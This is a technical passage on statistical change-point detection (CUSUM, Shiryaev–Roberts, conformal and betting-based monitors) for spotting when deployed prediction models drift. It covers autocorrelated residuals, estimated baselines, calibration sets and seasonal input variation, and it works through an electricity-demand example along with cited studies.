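Engineers call this fading of the signal "forecast recovery", and a deployed model can cause it even if the operator applies no statistical correction. Suppose the supplier adds the previous hour's demand to the model's inputs. After the factory opens, the higher demand enters those inputs and raises the next forecast, so the model's residuals behave like innovations. In the extreme case, the model forecasts that demand will equal that of the previous hour. The factory then produces a single residual 20 megawatts above normal, and the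 residuals average zero again from the next hour on.

Whether this loses information depends on how well the model uses recent outcomes. If past errors predict the next one, the faded signal is all that the data contain. But if the errors were independent and the model corrected each forecast by 90% of its last error, it would needlessly hide 90% of a lasting shift. The supplier could recover the full signal by also keeping a forecast that uses no recent outcomes and monitoring its errors.

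### When the correlation itself changes

A change may affect the persistence of the errors as well as their level. For example, if a weather feed fails and the model keeps using old readings, its errors may start to last longer. Polunchenko and Raghavan compared CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts for such changes, which they believed nobody had done before for Shiryaev–Roberts. In their model, the noise is standard normal throughout. The intercept and the coefficient jump from c₀ and φ₀ to c₁ and φ₁, and the monitor knows all four values. With m = c/(1 − φ) for the long-run level, they derive

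I = (φ₁ − φ₀)²/(2(1 − φ₁²)) + (1 − φ₀)²(m₁ − m₀)²/2.

The first term measures the change in persistence, and the second measures the shift in level after the monitor subtracts φ₀ times the previous value. When φ₁ = φ₀, the first term is zero and the formula reduces to the results above.

They simulated the run lengths, with two million runs for each average run length in their main table and one million for each delay. In that table, the observations were independent before the change, with c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. With an average run length of 1,000, the worst-case average delay was as follows.

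| φ₁ | Information number I | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10.37 | 11.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.08 | 5.31 |
| 0.9 | 52 | 3.65 | 3.74 |

CUSUM was slightly faster for every set of parameters tested, and the gap mostly narrowed as the post-change correlation became stronger. The changes in the three rows differ greatly in size, because an intercept of 1 leads to a level of 1 at φ₁ = 0, 2 at φ₁ = 0.5 and 10 at φ₁ = 0.9. The delays therefore don't show that correlation helps in general.

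The comparison also favours CUSUM because it uses the worst-case delay, which occurs when the change is at launch. Polunchenko and Raghavan also list delays for a late change, but at equal thresholds, which give the two procedures different false-alarm rates. Interpolating to equal average run lengths reverses the order and gives Shiryaev–Roberts a small advantage for late changes, as with independent data. At φ₁ = 0.5 and an average run length of about 970, the late-change delay is roughly 4.86 observations for Shiryaev–Roberts and 4.89 for CUSUM. At φ₁ = 0.01 and an average run length of about 630, the delays are 8.63 and 8.78.

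Some post-change correlations make detection especially slow. With independent observations before the change and an intercept that goes from 0 to 1, the information number is smallest at φ₁ = −1/3, where it is 0.34 instead of 0.5. In the simulations, with average run lengths from 100 to 400, the longest delays came at coefficients between −0.36 and −0.41. This worst case depends on holding the intercepts fixed as φ₁ varies. A negative coefficient reduces the final level, to 0.75 at φ₁ = −1/3, and the change in correlation is too small to make up for the loss. Fixing the levels m₀ and m₁ instead removes φ₁ from the second term of the formula, and the hardest case is then no change in correlation.

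Finally, Polunchenko and Raghavan plotted the delays of both procedures against the logarithm of the average run length, and the curves ran parallel to the first-order approximation (log γ)/I. Second-order optimality would produce such a constant gap. They conclude that both procedures are second-order optimal but leave the proof to future work. Simulations over a limited range of run lengths cannot rule out a gap that keeps growing very slowly.

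### What theorists have proved for dependent data

For general dependence, the likelihood ratio of each residual has to take the past into account:

Λ_n = (density of x_n given the past, after the change) / (density of x_n given the past, before the change).

The autoregressive score is a special case. If the densities are correct, Λ_n has mean 1 given the past, so the false-alarm bound holds without a further assumption, although results on detection delay require one.

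According to the survey *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that CUSUM stays first-order minimax optimal for dependent data under certain regularity conditions. *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax quickest change-point detection for dependent data* (Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky, 2015) proves a similar result for Shiryaev–Roberts. It constrains the probability of a false alarm in any period of a given length, up to a distant horizon, instead of the average run length. As the permitted probability goes to zero, the procedure is first-order optimal both for each fixed change time and in the worst case.

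Their central condition is complete convergence. Let Z_n be the sum of log Λ over the first n observations after the change. The average Z_n/n must approach a positive constant I quickly enough that, for every margin ε > 0,

Σ_{n=1}^{∞} P(|Z_n/n − I| > ε) < ∞.

The sum equals the expected number of hours at which the average evidence is off by more than ε. Complete convergence means that this number is finite. The worst-case result requires the condition to hold uniformly, so that it does not become weaker for later changes.

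Ordinary convergence would not be enough, because the delay is an average. Suppose the evidence nearly always settles to a rise of I per hour but occasionally stays low for a very long time. Every run would still end in an alarm, but the few longest runs could make the expected delay infinite. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules for General Non-i.i.d. Stochastic Models* (2024) makes the same distinction for sequential tests. There, convergence with probability one gives a lower bound on the time a test needs, but proving that a test attains the bound requires a condition on the speed of convergence.

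Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky show how to check complete convergence for Markov processes whose dependence on their starting point decays geometrically. Their examples include autoregressions, some with noise that becomes more variable after large shocks. But if a disturbance never fades, as when φ reaches 1, the information per hour from a level shift falls to zero and the theorem does not apply.

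Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only first-order optimality, and the exactly optimal rule can be more complicated than a fixed threshold. Cooper and Meyn point out that for Markov data and a change that is equally likely in each hour, the best threshold on the probability that a change has happened depends on the latest observation. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, shows why for continuous-time data. If the strength of the signal depends on the current observation, the probability of a change isn't enough to decide when to raise an alarm, because an operator may do better to wait when the next observations are likely to be unusually informative.

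The standard theory also assumes that the change time is unrelated to the data before it. In Cooper and Meyn's example, a car engine makes a noise, loses power and then seizes. If the seizure is the change, the earlier data contain warnings of it. They prove that when the hidden process has finitely many states and the penalty for early alarms is high, the usual model with separate data before and after the change becomes a close approximation.

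### Using the model's own predictive distribution

Some deployed models predict a whole probability distribution for the next outcome instead of a single number. This offers a way to remove dependence without fitting an autoregression. Let F_n be the cumulative distribution function that the model predicts for the outcome y_n, given everything known beforehand. The probability transform is

u_n = F_n(y_n),

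the predicted chance of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. For example, if the supplier's model predicts a normal distribution with mean 900 megawatts and standard deviation 20, an outcome of 930 gives u = 0.93. If the predicted standard deviation is 40 because of a storm, the same outcome gives 0.77 and counts as less surprising.

If the predictive distribution is correct and continuous, u_n is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever happened before, so it is independent of all earlier values, however complicated the dependence between the outcomes is. For counts or yes-or-no outcomes, the transform has jumps, and the monitor has to spread each jump out with an additional random number.

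The supplier can then set Λ_n = g(u_n) for any probability density g on the interval from 0 to 1, and the bound on the average run length holds. To look for a rise of μ, the supplier can convert u_n into a standard normal value z_n and set Λ_n = exp(μz_n − μ²/2). For autoregressive residuals with the correct predictive distribution, z_n is the innovation.

The predicted distribution, like the average score, must be correct given the past, not just over all hours. If a model always predicts a standard normal residual for the autoregression with φ = 0.5, its transformed values are uniform but correlated, and the false-alarm exponent is again 1/3. Predictions more than one step ahead have the same problem. If the supplier issues a correct 24-hour forecast every hour, each transformed value is uniform, but values less than 24 hours apart can still be correlated.

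The transform cannot reveal a shift that the model has already learned. If the model's predictive distribution adapts to the factory within a day, the transformed outcomes become uniform again, and the monitor has only that day's evidence for raising an alarm.

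## When the baseline is estimated from limited data

An electricity supplier estimates the normal mean and spread of its residuals from a baseline sample recorded before any change. Suppose the sample contains 100 hourly residuals. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 0.1, so it typically misses the true mean by about that much. This error is small compared with the shift of 1 that a new factory causes, but it affects the score of every later residual, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic multiplies those scores together.

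### How a small error grows

Suppose the true mean is 0.1 above the estimate and the design shift μ is 1. The earlier formula θ = 1 − 2b/μ, with an offset b of 0.1, then gives a false-alarm exponent of 0.8. With a perfect baseline, a threshold A of 5,607 gives an average run length of about 10,000 hours. Since the average run length grows as A^θ, the error in the baseline shortens it by a factor of roughly A^0.2, or 5.6.

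To keep the loss below a factor of 1.5 when the baseline estimate is off by one standard error, the supplier needs a standard error of about 0.023, which takes about 1,800 baseline hours, or 75 days. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of φ = 0.5, the supplier should monitor innovations. This shrinks the offset and the design shift in the same proportion, so θ is unchanged. But the correlation triples the variance of the average baseline residual, so the supplier needs three times as many hours. That is more than seven months, long enough for the season to change.

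These figures are approximate because the rule omits a constant factor that increases as θ falls. The Brownian approximation used earlier for correlated residuals includes that factor. It gives an average run length of about 2,700 hours after a miss of 0.1, a 3.8-fold loss, and a required baseline of nearly 1,200 hours for independent residuals.

Monitors for small shifts need much longer baselines, because halving the design shift roughly quadruples the hours of data required. With a design shift of 0.1, a baseline estimated from 100 hours has a 31% chance of being off by more than half the design shift in the harmful direction. Beyond that point, no practical threshold keeps false alarms rare.

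An error in the estimated standard deviation does similar damage. If the true standard deviation is s times the estimate, θ is 1/s² for any design shift. A standard deviation estimated from 100 normal residuals has a standard error of about 7%. If the true value is 7% above the estimate, θ is 0.87, and by the same rough rule the average run length falls to about a third.

### One monitor or the average of many

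If the baseline estimate is instead 0.1 too high, false alarms become rarer, and the Brownian approximation gives an average run length of about 42,000 hours. If one supplier has this error and another has the opposite error, their average run lengths are 42,000 and 2,700 hours, with a mean of more than 22,000 hours. That mean is over twice the target, even though the second supplier has false alarms almost four times as often as intended.

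The conditional average run length is the average for one particular baseline. The unconditional average run length is the mean of these averages over all the baselines the operator might have drawn, and a few baselines with very long run lengths can dominate it. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

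In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated 1,000 baselines for a CUSUM chart with a target average run length of 100. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 or 500 normal observations. Only about half of the charts reached the target. With 50 observations, more than 20% had an average run length below 50.

They also show that correcting the unconditional average makes the problem worse. Lucky baselines inflate that average, so bringing it down to 100 requires a lower threshold, which gives charts with unlucky baselines even more false alarms. Collecting more baseline data helps only slowly. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) reports that evening out the differences between users takes impractically large baseline samples, and *On the design of control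 charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (2020) finds that very large samples are necessary even when the shape of the distribution is known.

Gandy and Kvaløy instead use a resampling method called the bootstrap to decide how much to raise the threshold. The operator treats the baseline sample as the whole population, draws many new samples from it, and computes estimates and a threshold from each. The operator then calculates how far each threshold falls short of the one that would give the target run length on the original sample, and raises the real threshold by the shortfall that only 10% of the new samples exceed. In the simulations, about 90% of charts reached the target run length, and detection took only slightly longer.

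At a target of 100, the adjustment adds little delay. For the supplier, with 100 baseline hours and a target of 10,000, the Brownian approximation suggests that covering 90% of errors in the mean requires a threshold almost ten times as high. This adds four or five hours to the detection of a shift of 1. The bootstrap also needs a suitable distribution to draw from. When Gandy and Kvaløy used exponentially distributed data but drew the new samples from a fitted normal distribution, the charts missed the target too often. Drawing from the observed values worked much better.

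Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, argue that the conditional average does not matter to every operator. They defend self-starting charts, which compare each observation with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones. For independent normal data, a conversion based on Student's t distribution turns these comparisons into independent standard normal values. The usual thresholds then give exactly the usual average run length if the operator collects new baseline data after every alarm. Such an operator sees only one run from each baseline, so the average over many runs is the unconditional one.

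Their argument is correct for an operator who works this way. But Gandy and Kvaløy observe that operators usually keep their estimates after an alarm and sometimes run several charts on the same estimates. An unlucky baseline then causes repeated false alarms. Self-starting also weakens the signal, because an undetected change shifts the running mean. If a lasting shift follows 100 normal hourly residuals, then after another 100 hours new residuals differ from the running mean by only half the shift.

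### Why training residuals make a bad baseline

The supplier has thousands of residuals from the data on which it trained the model, but these tend to be smaller than the residuals on new data. Suppose the model predicts demand for each of the 168 hours of the week by averaging that hour over the past ten weeks. Each training outcome is part of the average that predicts it, so the training residuals have only 0.9 times the variance of demand around its true mean. A new outcome is not part of the average, so its residual has 1.1 times that variance. A baseline of training residuals therefore understates the variance by a factor of 1.22, which gives θ = 0.82 and, by the rough rule, a nearly fivefold loss in average run length. A more flexible model can understate the variance by much more. If no two training cases have the same inputs, a model that predicts each case from its nearest neighbour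 in the training data has training residuals of zero.

The baseline should therefore come from data not used to fit the model. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) divide the training data into three parts, fit a model to two of them and use the third as the baseline, repeating this until each part has served as the baseline. Users still get predictions from a model trained on all the data, while the monitor uses the three models trained on two thirds of it.

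If the operator keeps updating the model, the separation has to continue after release. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study clinical models that change over time. If the same patients' outcomes are used both to update the model and to monitor it, past outcomes influence later predictions, and the monitor's independence assumption can fail. They recommend assigning each incoming case to either updating or monitoring.

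### Allowing for a range of baselines

Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, replaces the point estimate of the baseline with a range of normal conditions. The operator specifies this range and a single condition that requires action. For example, a hospital might decide that it must act when its model misdiagnoses 20% of patients, whatever the usual rate is. Mei fixes the detection delay and makes false alarms as rare as possible under every normal condition at once, which reverses the standard problem of minimising delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.

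The rule raises an alarm when, for some possible change time, the log likelihood ratio of the post-change law against every normal law P in the range is at least a × I(P). Here I(P) is the information number for a change from P, and a is roughly the permitted delay. The average run length under P is then at least exp(a × I(P)), and the worst-case delay is about a plus a term that grows as √a. To first order, no rule can do better for any P in the range.

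Suppose the supplier's normal mean may lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 and it wants to detect a mean of 1. With a = 29 hours, the guaranteed average run length is about 10,700 hours if the normal mean is 0.2 and about 2 million if it is zero. A simpler choice is to run an ordinary CUSUM with the baseline at 0.2, the top of the range. Mei notes that this maximises the smallest average run length exactly. By the exponent rule, it still gives around a million hours when the mean is zero, so this supplier does not need the more elaborate rule. With either rule, uncertainty about the baseline lengthens the detection delay, which to first order is 29 hours instead of the 19 that would be enough if the supplier knew that the mean was zero.

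These results apply to independent observations from certain one-parameter families, and they require the range to contain the true baseline. When the post-change law is also unknown, Mei finds "no attractive definition of optimality" in earlier work and offers only a first-order definition.

### Estimating both means from the stream

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, use neither a separate baseline nor an assumed shift. Their generalised Shiryaev–Roberts statistic splits the record at every hour k and compares two explanations, one with separate means before and after the split and one with a single mean throughout. With the best-fitting means, the likelihood ratio for a split is

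exp{[k(m₁ − m)² + (n − k)(m₂ − m)²]/(2σ²)},

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the split, m is the average of all n residuals and σ is a known standard deviation. The statistic is the sum over k. On the five residuals used earlier (0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.8), it reaches 10.6, compared with 37 when the monitor knows the baseline and the shift. The most likely split is again just before hour 3.

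As with the generalised likelihood ratio, the usual bound on the average run length no longer applies. Huang and Veeravalli use a threshold that rises with time to keep the chance of any false alarm during the monitor's lifetime below a chosen level. For a year of hourly data and a 5% chance, the threshold on the logarithm of the statistic rises to about 79, far above 8.6, the logarithm of 5,607.

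This method cannot detect a change that comes too early. If the mean shifts by Δ standard deviations after k normal hours, then j hours later the log likelihood ratio for the true split is about

[kj/(k + j)] × Δ²/2.

However large j becomes, this never exceeds kΔ²/2. After 100 normal hours, a shift of 1 can add only about 50 to the logarithm, so the monitor will probably never detect it. For a shift of this size, the proof requires at least 632 normal hours before the change. Huang and Veeravalli recommend twice as many, which guarantees a 95% probability of an alarm within about 1,260 hours of the change. That bound is cautious; a rough calculation from the formula gives a typical delay closer to 150 hours, still about ten times the delay with a known baseline. For a shift of 0.5, the recommended number of normal hours is four times as large, or about seven months.

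The method assumes independent residuals whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The supplier still has to know σ or an upper limit on it. If the scores have known bounds, the supplier can get such a limit from them.

### Ranks instead of a fitted distribution

A conformal test martingale does not require a mean or standard deviation. It is a running bet against the hypothesis that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent observations from any single distribution are exchangeable. Vovk and colleagues build the bet from the ranks of the scores.

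Suppose the score is the signed residual and the supplier has 99 residuals so far, including the baseline. A new residual is larger than 90 of them. Its conformal p-value is (90 + u)/100, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the new residual's tie with itself. If the residuals are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first residual after a factory opens will tend to rank high.

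A bet on high ranks multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + (p − 0.5), which averages 1 when p is uniform. With p = 0.905, the factor is 1.405. Vovk and colleagues bet part of the capital on high ranks, bet part on low ranks and hold the rest in reserve. After each observation, they take 1% of the total and spread it evenly over the three parts. The total capital S is the conformal test martingale.

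One could raise an alarm when S reaches 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. But the capital dwindles while nothing changes. In the simulations by Vovk and colleagues, its median after a million observations was about 10^−1720, and a monitor that has to win all that back will detect a late change very slowly. The Shiryaev–Roberts version starts a new bet with one unit of capital at every observation and adds up what all the bets are worth:

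R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × S_n/S_{n−1}.

If R is 10 and the next observation multiplies the capital by 1.405, R becomes 11 × 1.405, or about 15.5. This multiplier, S_n/S_{n−1}, averages 1 given the earlier p-values, so the average run length is at least A. With A at one million, 100,000 simulated runs had a mean length of 1.125 million observations and a standard deviation of 1.123 million. The run lengths were close to exponentially distributed, and half were between 0.32 and 1.56 million. Vovk and colleagues warn that this spread is awkward when an alarm means retraining the model and retraining takes planning.

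The guarantee holds for a baseline of any length, because the p-values are exactly uniform from the first observation. But like the guarantee for self-starting charts, it holds only on average over baselines. If the first 100 residuals happen to be low, the next ones will rank too high until enough new residuals have joined the pool.

Betting on ranks also slows detection. Even with a very long baseline, a full bet on high ranks has an average log return of only about 0.21 per hour after a shift of 1, compared with 0.5 for the likelihood ratio. A differently shaped bet could come closer to 0.5, but the supplier would have to guess the form of the change.

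A second loss, which Vovk and colleagues call "decay", comes from ranking each new residual among all earlier ones. As post-change residuals accumulate, new ones no longer rank as unusual. In their test on wine data, one martingale stopped growing about 900 observations after the change. A monitor that has not raised an alarm by the time its martingale stops growing may never raise one.

Exchangeability also rules out autocorrelation, since a run of similar residuals is unlikely in a random order. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches before ranking them. This removes the order within each batch, but a humid week still raises all the residuals in a batch, and the supplier has to wait for each batch to fill. Weighted versions of the method relax the exchangeability assumption for some changes in the inputs.

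### A calibration set and a score that adapts

Ranking requires a score, which someone must usually choose before monitoring starts. This choice is hard when the system produces text, because text can change in many ways. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the score adapt as data arrive. At each step the monitor estimates when a change might have occurred in the stream so far and trains a classifier to tell apart the observations before and after that point. The classifier gives the next observation X_n a score f_n(X_n) between 0 and 1, which is high if X_n resembles the later observations.

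To turn the score into a fair bet, the monitor would have to subtract the average score in normal operation, which nobody knows. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, a baseline sample of m observations that the monitor uses again at every step. With f̄_n for the average of f_n over this set, the statistic is

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1})(1 + λ(f_n(X_n) − f̄_n)),

and they set the bet size λ to 0.5. Because the comparison is always with the calibration set, new data never become part of the baseline, as they do in conformal ranking.

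If f̄_n were the exact average, R would be an e-detector and the average run length would be at least A. Because f̄_n is an estimate, R is instead what Zhou and colleagues call an asymptotic e-detector. They prove that the average run length approaches a value of at least A as m grows. The proof assumes that the observations in the stream are independent and share one distribution before the change, and that the calibration set is an independent sample from that distribution. It also assumes that the scores are bounded and that the set of possible scoring functions is simple enough for their calibration averages to approach the true averages all at once. A further technical condition prevents very long runs from dominating the average.

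The classifier may learn from earlier observations in the stream but never from the calibration set. If it trained on that set, it could fit the set's quirks, and the calibration scores would be misleading in the same way as training residuals.

The theorem doesn't give the required size of m. In the proof, an error of e in the calibration average adds at most λ(1 + A)e to the expected rise of R per observation. So if the error for a given calibration set never exceeds e, the average run length with that set is at least A/(1 + λ(1 + A)e). With A = 300 and e = 0.04, this bound is only about 43 observations, although the actual average run length may be much longer.

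Zhou and colleagues therefore tested calibration sets of m = 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations on simulated streams without a change. One series of simulations used random scores from a fixed distribution, and the other used a classifier that kept retraining. They ran 2,000 streams for each setting, with targets for the average run length of up to 10,000. The average run length exceeded the target in every case except m = 10 with a target of 10,000. Based on these results, they used m = 30 in their experiments.

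Those experiments covered restaurant reviews, bird photographs and medical notes drafted by an AI scribe. Zhou and colleagues raised the share of reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance from 52% to 88%. They raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64% in one test and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. The scribe data came from a rheumatology department before and after a real update of the vendor's model. Each scribe observation was the difference between the draft and the note the clinician signed, which makes it a textual counterpart of a residual.

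One adaptive monitor used embeddings, which represent a text or an image as a list of numbers. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. A third averaged the statistics of the first two. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran conformal Shiryaev–Roberts monitors with scores fixed in advance.

On the reviews, the monitor that proposed questions was the fastest of the adaptive ones and only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. On the bird data, the averaged monitor was fastest. On the scribe data, every adaptive monitor was substantially faster than the fixed ones, and the averaged and embedding monitors were the fastest. The questions helped explain the change in the scribe data, where unneeded content in the drafts, or its removal by clinicians, had become less common. This matched what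 the rheumatologists reported.

These streams were easier to monitor than those in a deployment would be. Zhou and colleagues assembled them by sampling from pools of observations, which removes most of the dependence over time. The scribe streams had 100 observations before the change, and the monitor placed no bets during the first 75. The tests on streams without a change used the review and bird data but not the scribe data.

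### Why 30 observations appeared to be enough

Small bets partly explain why m = 30 succeeded when the earlier estimate was well over 1,000 baseline hours. A bet of 0.5 on a score between 0 and 1 can multiply the statistic by at most 1.5, whereas one residual of 2 multiplies the supplier's statistic by 4.5. In the simulations with fixed scores, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 typically misses the true mean by 0.04. An error of that size adds 2% per observation to the expected growth of R, compared with about 10% for the supplier's error of 0.1.

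Small errors still add up when the target run length is long. The Brownian approximation gives these average run lengths for one monitor with fixed scores and a calibration average one standard error too low.

| Target average run length | Approximate result with an unlucky set of 30 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 24 |
| 300 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 340 |

Over long runs, the small bets make the problem worse because they correspond to a design shift of only 0.11 standard deviations. In about 38% of calibration sets of 30, the baseline estimate is off by more than half that shift in the harmful direction, and the statistic climbs steadily even when nothing has changed.

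Averaging over calibration sets hides these monitors. Zhou and colleagues drew a new calibration set for each of their 2,000 simulated streams, so they measured the unconditional average run length. Some calibration sets happen to produce runs so long that the simulation had to stop them at 100,000 observations, and a modest share of such runs raises the average far above 10,000. This would explain why they called the results for fixed scores "extremely conservative". With a retrained classifier, the average was much closer to the target, probably because the score keeps changing and the calibration error does not push the statistic in the same direction for long.

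The approximation suggests that a hospital with one calibration set, a fixed score and a target of 10,000 observations would need on the order of 10,000 calibration observations to keep the loss from a one-standard-error miss below a factor of 1.5. With a target of 30 observations, a calibration set of 30 is enough, since the loss is a factor of 1.25.

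## When the inputs vary before any real change

Even an unlimited baseline sample describes only the conditions in which the operator collected it. An electricity supplier that records its baseline in spring learns how its demand model errs in spring. In summer the residuals may have a different mean or spread, even though demand still depends on temperature in the same way. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor that compares every residual with a single pre-change distribution will treat this seasonal difference as a change.

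### How the inputs affect the residuals

In this section, x stands for the model's inputs and r for the residual. At given inputs, the residual is the sum of a bias and some noise:

r = b(x) + σ(x) ε.

The bias b(x) is the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the prediction at inputs x. The noise has standard deviation σ(x), and ε is a random variable with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the same distribution for all inputs.

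If b is zero everywhere and σ is constant, x drops out of the formula, so changes in the inputs don't affect the distribution of the residuals. Otherwise, the mean residual is the average of b over the current inputs, and the variance is the average of σ² plus the variance of b. Both can change when the mix of inputs changes.

A model whose errors average zero can still be biased at particular inputs. Suppose the supplier's residuals average 0.5 standard deviations in hot hours, which make up a sixth of the year, and −0.1 in all others, so that the yearly average is zero. In a month when every hour is hot, the average is 0.5, which is half of a design shift of 1, so log Λ no longer tends to fall in normal operation.

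Noise that varies with the inputs causes a similar problem. If the noise in stormy weather is 1.5 times as large as the baseline suggests, the false-alarm exponent θ is 1/1.5², or about 0.44. At the earlier threshold of 5,607, the Brownian approximation then gives an average run length of only about 200 hours instead of 10,000.

Brief noisy spells do less harm than long ones. If the variance is 0.5 in a random half of the hours and 1.5 in the other half, θ is 0.95, but if the variance stays at 1.5 for a whole season, θ for that season is 0.67.

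### A seasonal example

Suppose the mean residual at observation n is 0.8 × sin(2πn/1000) standard deviations. It swings between −0.8 and 0.8 and repeats every 1,000 observations, or about six weeks of hourly data. The supplier uses a design shift of 1 and the same threshold, whose logarithm is 8.6.

Log Λ rises on average whenever the mean exceeds 0.5, which is the case for about 28% of the cycle. Over this stretch, the expected rise is

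Σ (0.8 sin(2πn/1000) − 0.5) ≈ 56,

more than six times the alarm level. The monitor will therefore raise an alarm in practically every cycle, usually within about 70 observations of the mean passing 0.5. If the supplier restarts it each time, there will be about six alarms per cycle.

The exponent θ is still 1 here, because the high and low stretches cancel over a full cycle and the product of the 1,000 scores averages exactly 1. But θ describes the limit of very high thresholds, and this monitor reaches its threshold in a fraction of a cycle, so θ does not reflect the problem. Raising the threshold is a poor solution, because the logarithm of the threshold would have to be well above 56, and detecting a real shift of 1 would then take more than 110 observations.

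The length of the cycle matters as much as its height because the expected rise in the logarithm is proportional to the period. A daily cycle of the same height adds only 1.3 before the evidence falls again, while a cycle of about 150 hours adds 8.6. Hourly monitors are therefore much less affected by a daily cycle in the residuals than by a weekly or yearly one.

### Correcting each residual for its inputs

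The most direct remedy is to estimate b(x) and σ(x) and to monitor

z = (r − b(x))/σ(x).

If ε is normal and both estimates are right, exp(z − 0.5) has a mean of 1 given the inputs and the past. The average run length is then at least the threshold A, whatever inputs arrive. If the model outputs a correct predictive distribution, the probability transform gives the same guarantee.

Hospitals have long used this method to monitor surgery. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, studied a chart that adjusts for each patient's Parsonnet score, which adds up points for age, diabetes and other risk factors. In data from a UK heart surgery unit, the fitted chance of death within 30 days is about 2.5% at a score of 0 and 19% at a score of 29. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with a score of 0 multiplies the evidence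 by 1.95 if they die and 0.98 if they survive. For a patient with a score of 29, the factors are 1.68 and 0.84. If the risk model is correct, the expected factor is 1 for every patient, so the bound holds for any mix of patients.

The actual false-alarm rate can still depend on the patient mix. Wittenberg calculated it for more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms in some cases. False alarms were more common when the average risk was lower. The bound still holds, because it is only a minimum, but the variation affects operators who calibrate the threshold to an exact average run length for one patient mix.

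The correction also needs more data than a single baseline mean does. If the supplier estimates a separate bias for each of ten temperature bands, it needs about 1,800 baseline hours in each band rather than 1,800 in total, because a long hot spell exposes the monitor to the error in a single band's estimate. There may be no baseline data for a record heatwave.

When only the size of the noise is in doubt, a simpler option is for the supplier to divide every residual by the largest plausible standard deviation of the noise. If that is 1.5, the bound holds in both calm and stormy weather, but the information number for a shift of 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.22. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) constructs a detector for a change in the mean of normal data with unknown variance. Its information number for a shift of 1 is ½ log 2, or 0.35. However,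 it assumes that the variance stays the same until the change, so it does not cover noise that grows every winter.

All these corrections treat the model's known weaknesses as normal. If the supplier's forecasts are poor in hot weather and the weather turns hot, the corrected residuals look normal even though the forecasts get worse. An operator who wants to detect this needs to monitor the uncorrected error too.

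### Using a known cycle

If the cycle is regular, the supplier can correct for the time of year instead of for the inputs. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions repeat after a fixed period. Its applications include electrocardiograms and vehicle counts at New York intersections.

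When a known periodic change is equally likely to begin in each hour, the exactly optimal Bayesian rule compares the probability that the change has happened with a threshold that varies over the cycle. As false alarms become rare, a single threshold is enough, and the delay then depends on the information number averaged over the cycle. In the seasonal example, subtracting the known wave leaves standard normal residuals, so a shift of 1 is as easy to detect as it would be without a season.

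This requires the supplier to know the cycle. If the season comes a tenth of a cycle early, the corrected residuals still swing by 0.49, almost half the design shift. Hourly data with a yearly cycle has 8,760 distributions, and each year provides one observation of each. The supplier therefore has to assume a smooth curve, and an unusual year will depart from it.

Most robust theory for changing data does not help here, because it assumes that the operator knows the pre-change law. Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Lubenia and Banerjee all make this assumption and allow only the post-change law to be unknown, though in some of this work it may also drift. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) is an exception. It lets both laws vary within known families and gives a CUSUM rule designed for the pair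 that is hardest to tell apart, which is the highest pre-change law and the lowest post-change law in each hour.

For the supplier, this means knowing that the normal mean lies within, say, 0.2 of the seasonal curve. The monitor then tests for a rise from 0.2 to 1 above the curve, with an information number of 0.32 instead of 0.5. If the supplier knows only that the mean lies between −0.8 and 0.8, a factory that opens at the bottom of the cycle raises the mean from −0.8 to 0.2, still within the normal range. No rule that keeps false alarms rare over this whole range can detect the factory quickly until the seasonal curve rises.

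### Tolerating small deviations

An operator may not care about small changes in quality, whatever causes them. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data, a test will detect even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%. His rule fits a smooth curve to the observed quality and raises an alarm when the curve differs from a baseline by more than

tolerance + margin.

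The margin allows for random error in the curve. It grows with the long-run variance of the observations, so the rule accounts for autocorrelation. As the number of observations per period grows, the chance of any false alarm up to a fixed horizon is at most a chosen level, and the chance of missing a larger deviation goes to zero. The horizon must be fixed because the rule gives all times equal weight. The theorem assumes that quality changes smoothly and that the errors around it have constant statistical properties and their dependence on one another fades over time.

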